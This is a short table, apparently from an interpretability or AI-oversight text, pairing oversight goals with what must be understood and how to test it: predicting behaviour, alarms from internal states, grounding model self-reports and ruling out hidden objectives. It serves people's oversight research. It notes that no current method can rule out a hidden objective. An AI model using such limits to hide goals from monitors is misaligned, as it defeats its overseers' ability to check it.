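| Predict answers to ordinary requests | The behaviour | Random trials, repeated after every update |
| Predict rare or unfamiliar cases | The mechanism, including when another one takes over | Inputs on which rival accounts disagree |
| Forecast the effect of an update | The mechanism, in the parts that the update changes | A prediction before the update and a test after it |
| Raise an alarm from internal states | Only the reading of a state that reliably goes with the harm | Cases where the state and the harm might come apart |
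| Prevent harm by changing an internal state | The mechanism around that state | Change the state and see whether the action changes |
| Ask a model about its present state | The report, which must also be grounded | Change the state and see whether the report follows |
| Choose a remedy after an incident | What the action depended on, at a coarse level | Reruns with edited evidence |
| Rule out a hidden objective | Nearly the whole mechanism | No current method is enough |
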